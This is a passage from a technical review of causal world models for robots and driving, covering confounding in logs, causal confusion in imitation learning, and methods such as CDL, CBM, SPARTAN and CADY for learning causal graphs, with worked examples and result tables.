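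Rezende and colleagues derived what the confounded model would learn from each of 500 randomly generated policies. The better the policy, the more overoptimistic the model's predictions were, because a good policy hugs only when hugging is rewarded. The model also produced worse plans in a small version of Pac-Man. In a 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right, its predictions about finding food were too optimistic.

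The proposed remedy relies on engineers being able to inspect their own agent. They choose a quantity z that lies between what the agent knows and what it does, such as the action it intended before random exploration changed it, and give z to the model as an input. Exploration must leave every action possible for every value of z. In the maze, the corrected model generated food in about half of its rollouts, as it should.

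The method also works on the floor. Suppose that on one push in five the robot ignores the operator's command and picks the strength by a coin toss, and that the log stores both the command and the push. The success rates are then:

| Operator's command | Gentle push carried out | Hard push carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Hard | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Average over commands | 0.50 | 0.75 |

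The averages equal the true effects even though the log doesn't record the floor. The floor can affect the push only through the command, so adjusting for the command is enough. Only one push in ten differs from what the operator wanted, far fewer than if every push were randomised.

Plans with several actions need the adjustment at every step. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) makes it using the recorded history up to each action. Rezende and colleagues' correction covers only changes of policy. They leave open whether the model stays accurate when something else in the environment changes.

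### Causal confusion

Confounding can also mislead a robot about why an expert acted. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well. On the road it never starts braking, because the light stays off until it brakes. A network that cannot see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

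De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in simulation by adding the previous action to the network's input, for instance as a small symbol on the screen of an Atari game. All the networks predicted unseen expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, a network given the previous action had a lower prediction error but also a lower score. The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment in which access to the car's past positions improved prediction of the recorded actions but cut the distance driven from 269 to 145.

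*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) used interventions to find the variables that a policy should rely on. The researchers trained one network to act on any subset of the variables, ran it with different subsets in the environment, and worked out from the rewards which variables helped. (Interventions can also test the arrows in a dynamics model's graph.) In the simulated one-legged Hopper, this took tens of episodes, whereas GAIL, another imitation method, needed about 1,500. The method was tested on tasks where the researchers had added the misleading variable themselves, and it needs observations that are already separated into meaningful variables. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed only networks that repeat the previous action, and its method required no interaction with the environment.

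*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that generalist robot policies still tie their actions to the camera viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and that no published fix has been shown to transfer from one instance of the problem to another. The paper adds a case in which a small network learns to correct an existing policy. The network is trained to predict the operator's action minus the policy's action, but the policy's action is also one of its inputs, so it can reproduce that part of the target by copying the input. More data cannot reduce this copying, because it is the exact solution to the training problem.

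### Robot and driving logs in 2026

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) provides the clearest recent test on real robots. A two-armed robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block lay outside the robot's initial view. The team fine-tuned the π₀.₅ policy separately on three sets of demonstrations and ran 30 trials of each resulting policy.

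When the policy was trained on recordings from operators who stood in the room and could see the block, it chose the correct arm in 50% of trials, which is chance. When the operators watched through the robot's camera but already knew where the block was, it chose correctly in 53%. In the third set, the operators made the robot lean over and look before they chose, and the policy picked the correct arm every time. It completed the whole task in 33%, 40% and 60% of trials respectively, so the remaining failures in the third set had causes other than the choice of arm. The policy learned to choose correctly once the recordings included the information the operators used to choose. Matching the camera views alone helped little because the operators already knew where the block was.

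Many offline world models mispredict the effects of actions more because the recordings lack some actions than because of hidden causes. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on expert recordings of four simulated tasks and tested them on new goals in the same environments. In the PushT recordings, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict the next state from that habit and make little use of the action it receives. When the team kept the state fixed and swapped the action, predictions changed less in the regions where the expert's behaviour was most predictable.

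Supplying true positions instead of images did not solve this for tasks with contact, where prediction errors on the new goals often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. With true positions, predictions stayed accurate on tasks that only required moving through free space. No variable is hidden when the true positions are supplied, so adjustment has nothing to correct, and the missing combinations have to come from new data or from assumptions about the mechanisms.

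Driving logs have a related gap. They record few crashes because drivers usually prevent them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) started two existing video models, Vista and GEM, half a second before 100 real collisions and gave them the car's actual path. Vista generated a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. Most often, the models avoided the collision by making the car leave the given path, for example by braking as a careful driver would. A model trained on both accident videos and ordinary driving generated the collision in 86% of cases, and a false one in 8% of similar but harmless clips. In a test with a dummy crossing in front of a real van, a planner using the new model chose to brake at every decision point, compared with 30% of them when using Vista. Confounding can make matters worse, since a driver may brake for a hazard that the camera missed.

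*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) trains video models with extra weight on actions that are rare in the log for a given scene. In the floor example, if the log records the floor type, the weight is one divided by the probability of the push on that floor. The estimated success rate for gentle pushes is then (405/0.9 + 5/0.1)/1000 = 0.5. This estimate is noisy because the five successes on sticky floors count ten times each. Weighting cannot help with an action of probability zero, because the log has no examples of it.

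Kim and colleagues also compute a certificate from the log that indicates when to trust a model's choice. The certificate is the planner's predicted advantage over each fixed action, minus a penalty for model error and thin coverage. In a simulated table-top pushing task, average regret (the loss compared with the best action) was 0.06 for decisions that passed and 0.38 for those that failed.

The method assumes that the effects are identifiable, and it can certify the wrong action when they are not, as in the slippery floor example. If the log does not record the floor's condition, it still contains 500 pushes of each strength, so coverage looks perfect. The model's predictions match the log, so its measured error is zero. The method would therefore certify the gentle push as better by 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27, when it is actually worse by 0.25.

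## Learning the causal graph from an agent's interactions

In the slippery-floor example, the robot was misled because its log omitted the floor's condition. Now suppose the log records the complete state as named variables, and only the causal arrows between them are unknown. The agent has to learn these arrows from its own transitions.

Every arrow in a dynamics model runs forward in time, so the agent has to decide only whether each arrow exists, not its direction. The world of the hand, the blocks and the clock has four inputs (H, B, K and C) and three outputs (B′, K′ and C′), so there are 12 possible arrows and 2¹² = 4,096 possible graphs. If the data are sufficient to test each arrow separately, the agent can run 12 tests instead of comparing all 4,096 graphs.

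### One test for each arrow

Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), the method that Wang and colleagues motivate with their two doors and a clock, settles each arrow with one test. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Given its parents, a variable is independent of everything except its own descendants (the causal Markov condition), and the data contain no independences beyond those that the graph implies (faithfulness).
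2. The record contains the full state, and the past affects the next state only through the current state and action.
3. Every variable influences its own next value.
4. No arrow connects two variables at the same time step or runs backwards in time.
5. Given the current state and action, the next values of different variables are independent of one another.

Under these assumptions, if variable i helps predict the next value of variable j even when the predictor already has the action and all the other current variables, the graph must contain an arrow from i to j. The same holds for the action, given the whole current state. Faithfulness implies the converse, that every real arrow shows up as a dependence of this kind. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) prove it in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*.

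To prove the theorem, suppose i still helps to predict j′ although no arrow joins them. Then some other variable Q must influence both. Q must be unrecorded, because the test already holds the recorded variables fixed. It also cannot persist from one step to the next, because the record would then omit part of the state. Variable i has two causes, Q and its own previous value. Two independent causes of one effect become informative about each other once the effect is known. For example, if the lawn is wet and it has not rained, the sprinkler probably ran. Given the current i, then, its previous value would provide information about Q, and through Q about j′. The past would help to predict the future beyond what the current state provides, which assumption 2 rules out.

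For actions, the proof assumes that nothing unrecorded influences the choice of action. An operator who chooses actions after seeing the slippery floor violates this assumption, and the test would then add an arrow from push to box even if pushing had no effect.

Faithfulness can also fail in an ordinary log. In the example where the hand ran at 2 on even clock readings and at 0 on odd ones, a predictor of B′ works equally well with either the hand or the clock removed, as long as it keeps the other. The test therefore draws no arrow to B′ from either, although the hand is the true cause. Wang and colleagues warn that the same problem can arise in robotics when the state includes both an arm's joint angles and the position of its gripper, which the joint angles determine.

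### A lamp and a switch

CDL measures dependence by conditional mutual information (CMI):

CMI(i → j) = average over transitions of log [ p(s′ⱼ | s, a) / p(s′ⱼ | s without sᵢ, a) ]

The numerator is the probability a predictor gives the observed outcome when it sees every input. The denominator is the probability given by a predictor that sees every input except variable i. If i is irrelevant, the two are equal and the logarithm is zero. CDL draws the arrow when the average logarithm reaches a threshold ε.

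Take a switch that is on half the time, and a lamp that copies it with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. With the switch as an input, a predictor gives probability 0.9 to what happens in nine transitions out of ten and 0.1 in the tenth. Without the switch, it can only give 0.5 each time. Using natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat,

CMI = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

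With a threshold of 0.01, CDL draws the arrow easily.

The same threshold can miss the arrow if a relay sits between the switch and the lamp, even when the state includes the relay's position. Say the relay connects the two in only 1% of transitions. In the other 99%, the lamp stays as it was, so the switch adds nothing to the prediction and the log ratio is zero. The average is then 0.01 × 0.368 ≈ 0.004, which is below the threshold, although the switch controls the lamp as strongly as before whenever the relay is closed. A longer log of the same kind would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it above the threshold.

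Lowering the threshold to 0.003 would recover the arrow, but it would also admit any false arrow whose estimated CMI reaches 0.003 because of errors in the networks. In their tests, Cao and colleagues used thresholds from 0.02 for a simulated chemistry task to 0.002 for a robot arm, which affects an object only during contact. The other remedy is to change the data by having the agent close the relay in half of its transitions, which raises the average to 0.18.

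### One network per variable

The formula needs a separate predictor for every pair of variables, because each test leaves out a different input. With the 23 state variables of CDL's robot task, that would mean 23² = 529 networks. Wang and colleagues need only 23, one for each next-step variable, because a mask can switch off any input:

1. The network turns the action and each current variable, separately, into a feature vector of 64 or 128 numbers.
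2. It replaces the features of every masked input with −∞.
3. It takes the largest value at each position across all the feature vectors, so a masked input can never contribute.
4. A second, small network turns the result into a probability distribution for the next value.

CDL is trained to maximise the sum of three log-likelihoods: one with no inputs masked, one with a single randomly chosen input masked, and one with every input masked except the parents found so far. The first two give the numerator and denominator of the ratio in the CMI, and the third trains the model the planner uses. CDL computes the CMI on a tenth of the data, held out from training, so that it does not mistake memorised examples for dependence.

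### Exploring where an arrow may be missing

Since rare events can hide an arrow, CDL also trains a policy to collect informative transitions. Its reward is

r = tanh( τ × Σⱼ log [ p̂(s′ⱼ | s, a) / p̂(s′ⱼ | parents of s′ⱼ) ] )

where p̂ is a learned probability, τ is a scaling factor and tanh keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The reward is high when the dense predictor does better than the one restricted to the current graph, a sign that the graph lacks an arrow. In the lamp example, a graph without the switch would earn the agent a reward each time it closed the relay. The reward gives little incentive to look for superfluous arrows, because a graph with too many arrows predicts familiar transitions about as well as the dense model.

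Wang and colleagues compared this policy with two others on a simulated robot arm, using 1.8 million transitions for each. With CDL's reward, the learned graph classified 90.2% of possible arrows correctly, compared with 89.1% for uniformly random choices among the robot's skills and 88.9% for a curiosity reward based on prediction error. The gain over random choice is small, about six of the graph's 552 (23 × 24) possible arrows. The agent with the curiosity reward kept moving the one cube it could lift, because a moving cube is hard to predict, and learned less about the obstacles around it. All three policies chose among ready-made skills such as reaching, grasping and pushing, which already make contact far more common than random motor commands would.

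### Variables that the planner can drop

Once CDL has learned the graph, it can sort variables into the types described earlier by following the arrows. Controllable variables are the descendants of the action, over any number of steps. Action-relevant variables are the uncontrollable ancestors of controllable ones. CDL drops all other variables from the planner's state, leaving a state abstraction, a smaller description of the state that still suffices for planning.

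In the robot task, the gripper's position, the joint angles and a movable red cube are controllable. A green cube fixed to the table and a blue cube that moves at random are action-relevant because they can block the arm. Three markers that drift without touching anything are irrelevant. The abstraction therefore keeps 14 of the 23 variables. The same abstraction works for reaching, lifting and stacking because it depends only on the dynamics.

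### The CDL experiments

Wang and colleagues tested CDL in two main simulations. The chemical environment has ten objects, each with a position and one of five colours. An action recolours one object, and the objects downstream of it in a hidden graph then change colour according to a fixed table of probabilities. The hidden graph is a chain, a collider (in which several objects influence the same one) or a full graph, the densest of the three. The second simulation is the robot arm with its cubes and markers. The rival method, Reg, learns a graph with a sparsity penalty on every arrow. Recall is the share of true arrows that a method finds, and precision is the share of its arrows that are true.

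| Environment | Method | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | CDL | 100.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Reg | 99.4% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Chemical, chain | CDL | 100.0% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | Reg | 99.7% | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Chemical, full | CDL | 99.1% | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| | Reg | 97.7% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Robot arm | CDL | 90.2% | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| | Reg | 84.4% | 0.46 | 0.84 |

Accuracy overstates how well both methods recover the graph, because most possible arrows do not exist. The robot results imply that the true graph has about 135 of the 552 possible arrows, so a graph with no arrows would score about 76%. CDL's structural Hamming distance (SHD) from the true graph is about 54, against 86 for Reg. CDL adds one or two false arrows per run and misses about 50 true ones, many of them from the two obstacles, which the arm seldom touches. A model without those arrows cannot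 predict that the green cube will stop the gripper.

For these scores, Wang and colleagues searched after training for the threshold that best matched the true graph, and did the same for Reg. The scores show how well the CMI values separate true arrows from false ones, but an agent in an unknown environment would have to choose ε without knowing the true graph.

On states like those in training, CDL and the dense models predicted about equally well. The researchers created OOD states by moving the objects in the chemical environment, or the markers on the robot's table, far outside the training range, and measured how accurately the models predicted the other variables. CDL's accuracy barely changed, while the dense models' accuracy fell by 60 to 90% in some of the more complex environments. However, a dense graph neural network matched CDL in the collider environment when the displacement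 was ten times smaller, and one of CDL's three robot runs lost some accuracy because its graph included a false arrow from a marker.

Any model with the right graph passes this test automatically, as in the example of the doors and the clock. The test shows that dense networks can learn to rely on irrelevant inputs and that CDL mostly avoids this. It does not cover true causes with unfamiliar values, such as a cube at a height the arm has never reached. A correct graph does not protect the model from errors in that case.

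For the downstream tasks, the researchers froze the dynamics model, learned a reward predictor for each task and planned with the cross-entropy method. CDL learned to lift and stack cubes from the fewest examples and earned the most reward on out-of-distribution states. Its advantage in learning speed was smaller on the easier tasks of matching colours and reaching a point. Reg learned lifting and stacking more slowly because its less accurate graphs left irrelevant variables in the planner's state.

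In a third environment, five objects of different weights push one another around a 5 × 5 grid. Its designers had described the causal graph as having arrows only from heavier objects to lighter ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a light object against the wall also stops a heavy one, so every object influences every other. CDL and Reg both recovered this graph perfectly, but because it is dense, they had no advantage over a dense model. The designers had left out half of the arrows between objects, which shows that hand-drawn graphs can be wrong even when the people drawing them wrote the simulator.

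### Charging for arrows

A sparsity penalty finds the graph during training. The model learns a probability for every arrow and maximises

average log-likelihood − λ × number of arrows

where λ is the price of one arrow. The connection with CMI is close. If the other inputs are already in place, adding the switch raises the average log-likelihood of the lamp by exactly its CMI. An ideal optimiser would therefore keep the arrow when the CMI exceeds λ, which makes λ a threshold under another name. An arrow worth 0.368 nats survives almost any reasonable price, and the one behind the relay survives only if λ is below 0.004.

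The two approaches fail differently on the log where hand speed and clock reading always change together. The independence test omits both arrows. The penalized model keeps one, because keeping both would increase the penalty without improving prediction and keeping neither would make prediction worse, but the log doesn't determine which one.

The penalty also acts while the networks are still learning. Wang and colleagues found that Reg drew false arrows to the markers, which move at every step and so offer many small gains in likelihood. It also dropped true arrows from the obstacles, which rarely matter. A stronger penalty would have removed more false arrows but also more true ones.

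Prediction error gives little guidance about how large the penalty should be, so a researcher who compares only prediction errors could easily choose a model whose graph is useless. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) compares the same networks with and without the penalty on scenes of interacting objects. For a state-space model, a kind of recurrent sequence network, removing the penalty raised the squared error only from 0.00029 to 0.00035, but raised the SHD from 1.41 to 16.40 because the model connected every pair of objects. The penalty worked much less well for a transformer, where removing it hardly changed the error and raised the SHD from 11.15 to 16.81.

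Several later systems keep the penalty but apply it differently. *SPARTAN* (2024) penalizes a transformer for the expected number of arrows in a graph that it redraws at every step. *BECAUSE* (2024), a method for learning from logged data, reports that the penalty's coefficient was crucial to performance and replaces it with a threshold on the p-value of an independence test, though this threshold is still set separately for each environment.

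The amount of data matters too. Madapathi (2026) reports in *Outcome-Aware Agents* that penalties in an earlier version of the model erased every edge. With a retuned penalty, the new version recovered 10-variable graphs exactly from 2,000 transitions, but with only 500 it had removed no edges by the end of training.

### Scoring outcomes instead of predicting them

CDL's networks output a mean and a spread for each next value, which suits smooth changes. But contact causes abrupt changes. A cube stays still until the gripper touches it and then moves at once, and a network trained on limited data tends to smooth over the jump. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* with Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM).

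CBM uses an implicit model, a network that scores any proposed next value of a variable. In training, the network learns to score the recorded value above 512 randomly drawn alternatives. To predict, it scores 8,192 candidates for each variable and picks the one with the highest score.

Estimating CMI from such scores is prone to two errors. An earlier method trained an additional network to capture only the information that variable i adds, but that network learned to predict the outcome from the other inputs, so the estimates showed dependence where there was none. CBM instead subtracts the score computed without i from the score computed with it. The second error occurs when the outcome is almost certain, as for an object at rest. The scores then form a narrow peak that random samples almost always miss, which distorts the estimate, so CBM adds a penalty that flattens the scores.

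CBM also differs from CDL in which variables its abstraction keeps. CDL keeps every variable that the agent can control, even if the task involves only one cube out of four, and drops a traffic light because a car cannot change it. CBM also applies the CMI test to the reward, then keeps the reward's parents and all their ancestors, so it keeps the traffic light if a driving reward depends on it. In theory, these variables are the smallest set that preserves the value of the best policy.

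Wang and colleagues compared implicit and explicit models on the same data in two robot simulations, each with 40 added distractor variables. One simulation contained several blocks. In the other, the robot used an L-shaped tool to pull a distant block within reach and put it in a container. The lower three rows of the table give the share of variables that each model correctly kept or dropped for a task.

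| Measure | Explicit model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|
| Graph accuracy, blocks | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Graph accuracy, tool use | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Abstraction accuracy, picking | 53.2% | 95.7% |
| Abstraction accuracy, stacking | 59.6% | 95.7% |
| Abstraction accuracy, tool task | 80.0% | 98.8% |

Improving the graph by three points improved the abstraction by 19 to 43 points. This is probably because the abstraction follows arrows backwards from the reward, so one false arrow from a distractor into the gripper brings in the distractor and all its ancestors. For planning, the location of a graph's errors can matter more than their number. The comparison used the true causes of the reward to isolate the dynamics model.

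When CBM also had to learn what causes the reward, it needed about as many episodes as a policy given the correct abstraction on the picking task and two simulated locomotion tasks. On the tool task, an agent without any abstraction learned only to grasp the tool. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant variables with noise, CBM's policies kept their success rates in picking and stacking. CDL's policies did not, because CDL's abstraction still included cubes that the task did not need.

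Implicit models still missed true arrows that mattered only occasionally, whereas explicit models drew more false arrows. Implicit models are also slow, taking 163 seconds to predict 25,000 transitions, compared with 6 seconds for the explicit model. Using 1,024 candidates instead of 8,192 cut the implicit model's time to 26 seconds, and its error stayed close to the best.

### Exploring for control

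Cao and colleagues also studied which data to collect. Their framework, Empowerment through Causal Learning (ECL), uses empowerment, the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow. Empowerment is high where different actions lead to reliably different results, and near zero where the agent's choice makes no difference, as with the clock.

ECL first trains a dense dynamics model and finds a graph, using either CDL's test or a sparsity penalty. It then freezes the dynamics network and alternates between training an exploration policy to seek states where empowerment is higher under the graph-based model than under the dense one, and revising the graph with the new data. In practice, the policy maximises only one term of this difference, the divergence between the two models' predictions. Finally, the agent learns a task with an added reward for visiting states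 that the dense model predicts better than the graph-based one, so that mistakes in the graph do not restrict the policy.

ECL's benefit is clearest where the first graph was poor. In the full chemical graph, ECL with the independence test raised recall from CDL's 0.92 to 0.97 and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.94 to 0.97. With a sparsity penalty, it raised recall from Reg's 0.79 to 0.90. On the robot arm, it reached about 90% accuracy, about the same as CDL. ECL added under 10% more computation in the two chemical environments where the team measured it.

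These gains may not come from exploration alone. The CDL and Reg scores in the comparison match those of the 2022 experiments, including the standard deviations, which suggests that Cao and colleagues reused them without retraining. ECL also used a different learning rate and batch size.

In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) reward an agent for reaching states where it is uncertain about the causal graph. The agent learns a probability for each arrow and seeks states where those probabilities are closest to one half. It then sets one variable to a new value and checks whether its predictions for the others change. Adding this check raised accuracy on out-of-distribution states in a chemical environment with a forked graph by 15 points with two noisy objects, but by only 3.5 points with six. In the chain environment it made almost no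 difference, and the standard deviations ranged from 4 to 14 points. The check is easy in a simulator, which can open a door by changing a number, but a robot has to find an action that opens it.

### Planning over many graphs

All these methods end by applying a threshold to the evidence about each arrow to decide whether to include it in the graph. Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) argue in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* that noisy or incomplete data often fit several graphs about equally well, and that a planner should consider all of them. Their model, CADY, keeps a probability for every arrow.

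CADY first trains a dense network on the robot's data. It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, adding up the network's sensitivity to that input along a path from zero to the input's actual value. It rescales these contributions into probabilities between 0.02 and 0.98 for the arrows in the causal graph. A second network learns the dynamics while a mask, resampled from these probabilities at every prediction, switches inputs on and off. The planner uses the same random masks, so an action sequence scores well only if it works under many different graphs.

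To measure the effect of the distribution, Murillo-González and colleagues replaced it with a single fixed graph. Performance fell by 3.2% on balancing a pole and by 5.8% on pushing an object with a simulated arm, so the distribution's benefit was modest. The differences between CADY and PETS, an ensemble of dense networks, were larger. With varying amounts of noise in its position estimates, a simulated wheeled robot completed one route in 85.7% of trials with CADY and 55.7% with PETS. On a steeper route, it succeeded in 27% of trials with CADY and 2.8% with PETS. CADY also needed about a twentieth as much computation per prediction as PETS on the pushing task.

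Robustness to noise does not explain the whole gap. A second set of trials on the first route varied the planner's settings. In these trials, PETS succeeded 45% of the time with perfect position estimates and 93% with moderate noise, so part of its trouble must have come from how its model and the planner worked together. On the steep route, PETS did slightly better than CADY at two of the higher noise levels, although both rarely succeeded.

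Murillo-González and colleagues call their model "causally-informed" but acknowledge that integrated gradients were not designed as a causal test. The method measures which inputs a dense network relies on, so if the network learned to predict the block from the clock, the method gives the clock a high probability.

The distribution also treats the arrows as independent, so it cannot represent some kinds of uncertainty. In the log where the hand and the clock always change together, the evidence supports an arrow from one or the other. If each arrow has an independent probability of one half, a graph will contain both arrows a quarter of the time and neither arrow another quarter. CADY also draws a new mask at every step, so a single rollout can treat the hand as the cause at one step and the clock as the cause at the next, which matches neither explanation.

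## Contact and graphs that change with the state

CDL learns one fixed graph for all situations. This helps only if the graph leaves out many possible arrows, as the grid of objects that push one another showed. Most of the evidence that graphs of physical dynamics have few arrows comes from simulations that researchers built for the purpose. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, tested this assumption on standard robot-control tasks.

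### Finding missing arrows with the Jacobian

A simulator computes the next state as a function of the current state and the action. The Jacobian of that function is a table with a row for each next-step variable and a column for each current variable and action. Each entry is a slope, the change in the row's variable per unit of change in the column's variable, for a tiny change while everything else stays the same. For the hand, the blocks and the clock, leaving out the noise, the table is:

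| | B | K | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| K′ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The three nonzero entries correspond to the graph's three arrows. Because the rules are linear, the slopes are the same in every state. Slopes usually vary, though, and then a zero in one state does not rule out an arrow. If the second block's rule were K′ = B², the slope would be zero at B = 0, even though B determines K′ completely. If the slope were zero in every state, changing B could never change K′, so there would be no arrow from B to K′.

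Pandaram and colleagues used MuJoCo Playground, a differentiable simulator that makes it possible to compute these slopes from the true dynamics without a learned model. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy for each of eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of control problems. They then recorded a million steps per task, with noise added to the actions, and looked for entries that stayed below 10⁻¹² at every step.

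| Task | State variables | Entries that were always zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 8 | 0 of 64 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 4 | 0 of 16 |
| Finger, spinning an object | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| Finger, turning an object | 6 | 0 of 36 |
| Running cheetah | 18 | 17 of 324 (5%) |
| Running walker | 18 | 17 of 324 (5%) |
| Swimmer | 16 | 30 of 256 (12%) |
| Reaching arm | 4 | 3 of 16 (19%) |

The table covers the effects of state variables on one another. In all eight tasks, every action affected every state variable at some point. The table's counts are upper limits on the number of missing arrows, because more varied data could reveal new dependences but not remove any.

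*Dynamic Sparsity* does not explain the counts, but a simple explanation fits them. A cheetah on flat ground runs the same way wherever it is, so its horizontal position affects only its own next value, leaving 17 of the 18 entries in its column empty. Two such coordinates would account for the swimmer's 30 zeros, and one would account for the reaching arm's 3. If this is right, a fixed graph could add only one fact in these tasks, that the robot's location or overall direction doesn't affect how it moves. The other variables are all connected because the parts of the body are joined, and a torque at one joint accelerates the others within the same step.

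The test counts any influence above 10⁻¹² as an arrow, however little it matters for prediction. CDL's threshold would drop the weakest of these, so a usable approximate graph might have fewer arrows than the table shows, though the study did not measure this.

### Contact switches arrows on and off

Many entries were zero part of the time. In the finger tasks, more entries were zero while the object spun freely than while the finger pushed it. In the ball-and-cup task, where a string ties the ball to the cup, more entries were zero when the string was slack than when it was taut or the ball lay in the cup. For the cheetah, the number of zeros varied with the gait. In each task the share of zeros took only a few values, and most entries stayed zero or nonzero for several steps before switching. The entries for the reaching arm, which touches nothing, never switched.

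Suppose the second block stands some distance from the first. K′ = 0.6B when the two touch and K′ = 0 when they don't. A fixed graph has to keep the arrow from B to K′ because contact is possible. It also needs arrows to K′ from the positions of both blocks, because the positions determine whether the blocks touch. Contact therefore adds arrows to the fixed graph, even though most of the time few of them matter.

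Pandaram and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary network learns these zeros on its own. They trained a network with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state, then computed its Jacobian and counted slopes below 10⁻⁶ as zero. Training produced some zeros, but far too few. Adding the simulator's true slopes to the training loss produced more, but the share was still orders of magnitude below the true one, and next-state predictions hardly changed. Penalizing all slopes also produced more zeros but made predictions worse. Penalizing only the slopes that should have been zero did not make predictions worse, but it requires knowing in advance which slopes those are.

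The result is partly due to the test. The network uses a smooth activation function whose slope is never exactly zero, so a zero in its Jacobian requires contributions to cancel almost perfectly. A slope of 10⁻⁵ counts as an arrow even if it has no practical effect. The experiment shows that a plain network does not produce a clean graph, but Pandaram and colleagues did not test whether the leftover slopes cause errors in unfamiliar states.

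### A new graph at every step

A local causal graph contains only the arrows that are active in the current state. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner give the example of two billiard balls, which have no arrow between them when far apart but affect each other when about to collide. With five balls, a fixed graph needs all 20 arrows between different balls, because any two might collide. When two balls do collide, only two of those arrows are active.

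SPARTAN is a transformer that represents each object as a token, a vector of numbers, and predicts the object's next token. In ordinary attention, every token receives at least a little information from every other, and the model can predict well even if the true cause does not have the largest weight. Reading a graph off these weights with a threshold can therefore add false arrows and lose true ones. SPARTAN makes each connection all or nothing:

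1. For each pair of objects i and j, the network computes a score from their tokens and turns it into a probability.
2. It draws a 1 or a 0 with that probability. After a 0, object i receives nothing from object j in that layer.
3. It combines what object i receives from the remaining objects by ordinary attention.
4. After the last layer, it counts the routes by which information could have travelled from j to i. The local graph has an arrow from j to i if there is at least one.

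The count is the matrix product Ā = (A_L + I) … (A₂ + I)(A₁ + I), where A_l is the binary matrix sampled in layer l and the identity matrix I links each object to itself. The product is necessary because information can travel through an intermediate object. If a plank passes information to a ball in the first layer and the ball passes it to a wall in the second, the wall depends on the plank although no single layer connects them.

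Training minimises the expected number of routes, subject to the constraint that the prediction error stays at or below that of a fully connected model. Lei and colleagues chose a constraint because a fixed penalty per arrow was hard to set, and too large a penalty removed every connection. Under this constraint, the model starts to remove arrows only once it predicts well enough.

The SPARTAN experiments used versions of Pong with altered physics, CREATE (a two-dimensional simulator with balls, ladders and cannons) and recordings of real traffic. The table gives the prediction error, whose units differ between domains, followed by the structural Hamming distance (SHD) from the reference graph.

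| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 / 1.51 | 246.6 / 1.17 | 0.52 / 6.84 |
| Ordinary transformer | 8.83 / 6.37 | 265.5 / 6.29 | 0.51 / 10.6 |
| Fixed graph | 11.36 / 5.42 | 277.4 / 8.77 | – |

The fixed-graph model could not run on traffic because the number of vehicles varies. It also uses a simpler network than the other two, so the graph alone does not explain its higher error. For the ordinary transformer, Lei and colleagues picked the attention threshold that best matched the true graph, an advantage it would not have in practice. The traffic graphs come from human labels, which the researchers call subjective.

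The local graphs helped more when the scene changed. Removing objects that had no influence on the predicted object disturbed SPARTAN's predictions much less than the ordinary transformer's. The fixed graph was also robust in Pong, where the true graph stays nearly the same over time, but it was less robust than SPARTAN in CREATE. SPARTAN also adapted better to altered physics when given five recordings. It keeps its network unchanged and searches for a single vector that describes the alteration. This worked even for combinations of changes absent from training. Lei and colleagues expect this method to fail for completely new behaviour, such as a ball that teleports.

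In *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, Petri, Asprino and Gangemi apply the same kind of penalty to a state-space model. Each object's vector first passes through a recurrent layer that predicts how the object would move by itself. An attention layer then adds the effects of other objects, and the penalty applies only to that layer. On Pong, the model's graph was about as accurate as SPARTAN's, but their own sparse transformer did much worse. They did not have SPARTAN's code and attribute the gap to differences in implementation. A penalty on arrows evidently does not guarantee an accurate graph, even in a game as simple as Pong.

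### One graph for each kind of situation

Zhao and colleagues use a small set of causal graphs instead of a new one at each step. Their example is a door that opens when pushed unless it is locked. Their model learns a meta-causal graph, which consists of one graph for each kind of situation, called a meta state, and a rule that assigns every state to a meta state. The model turns the current state into a vector, finds the nearest entry in a short list of learned vectors, and converts that entry into a probability for each arrow in the graph. All states assigned to the same entry share a graph. A curiosity reward sends the agent to states where the graph is uncertain.

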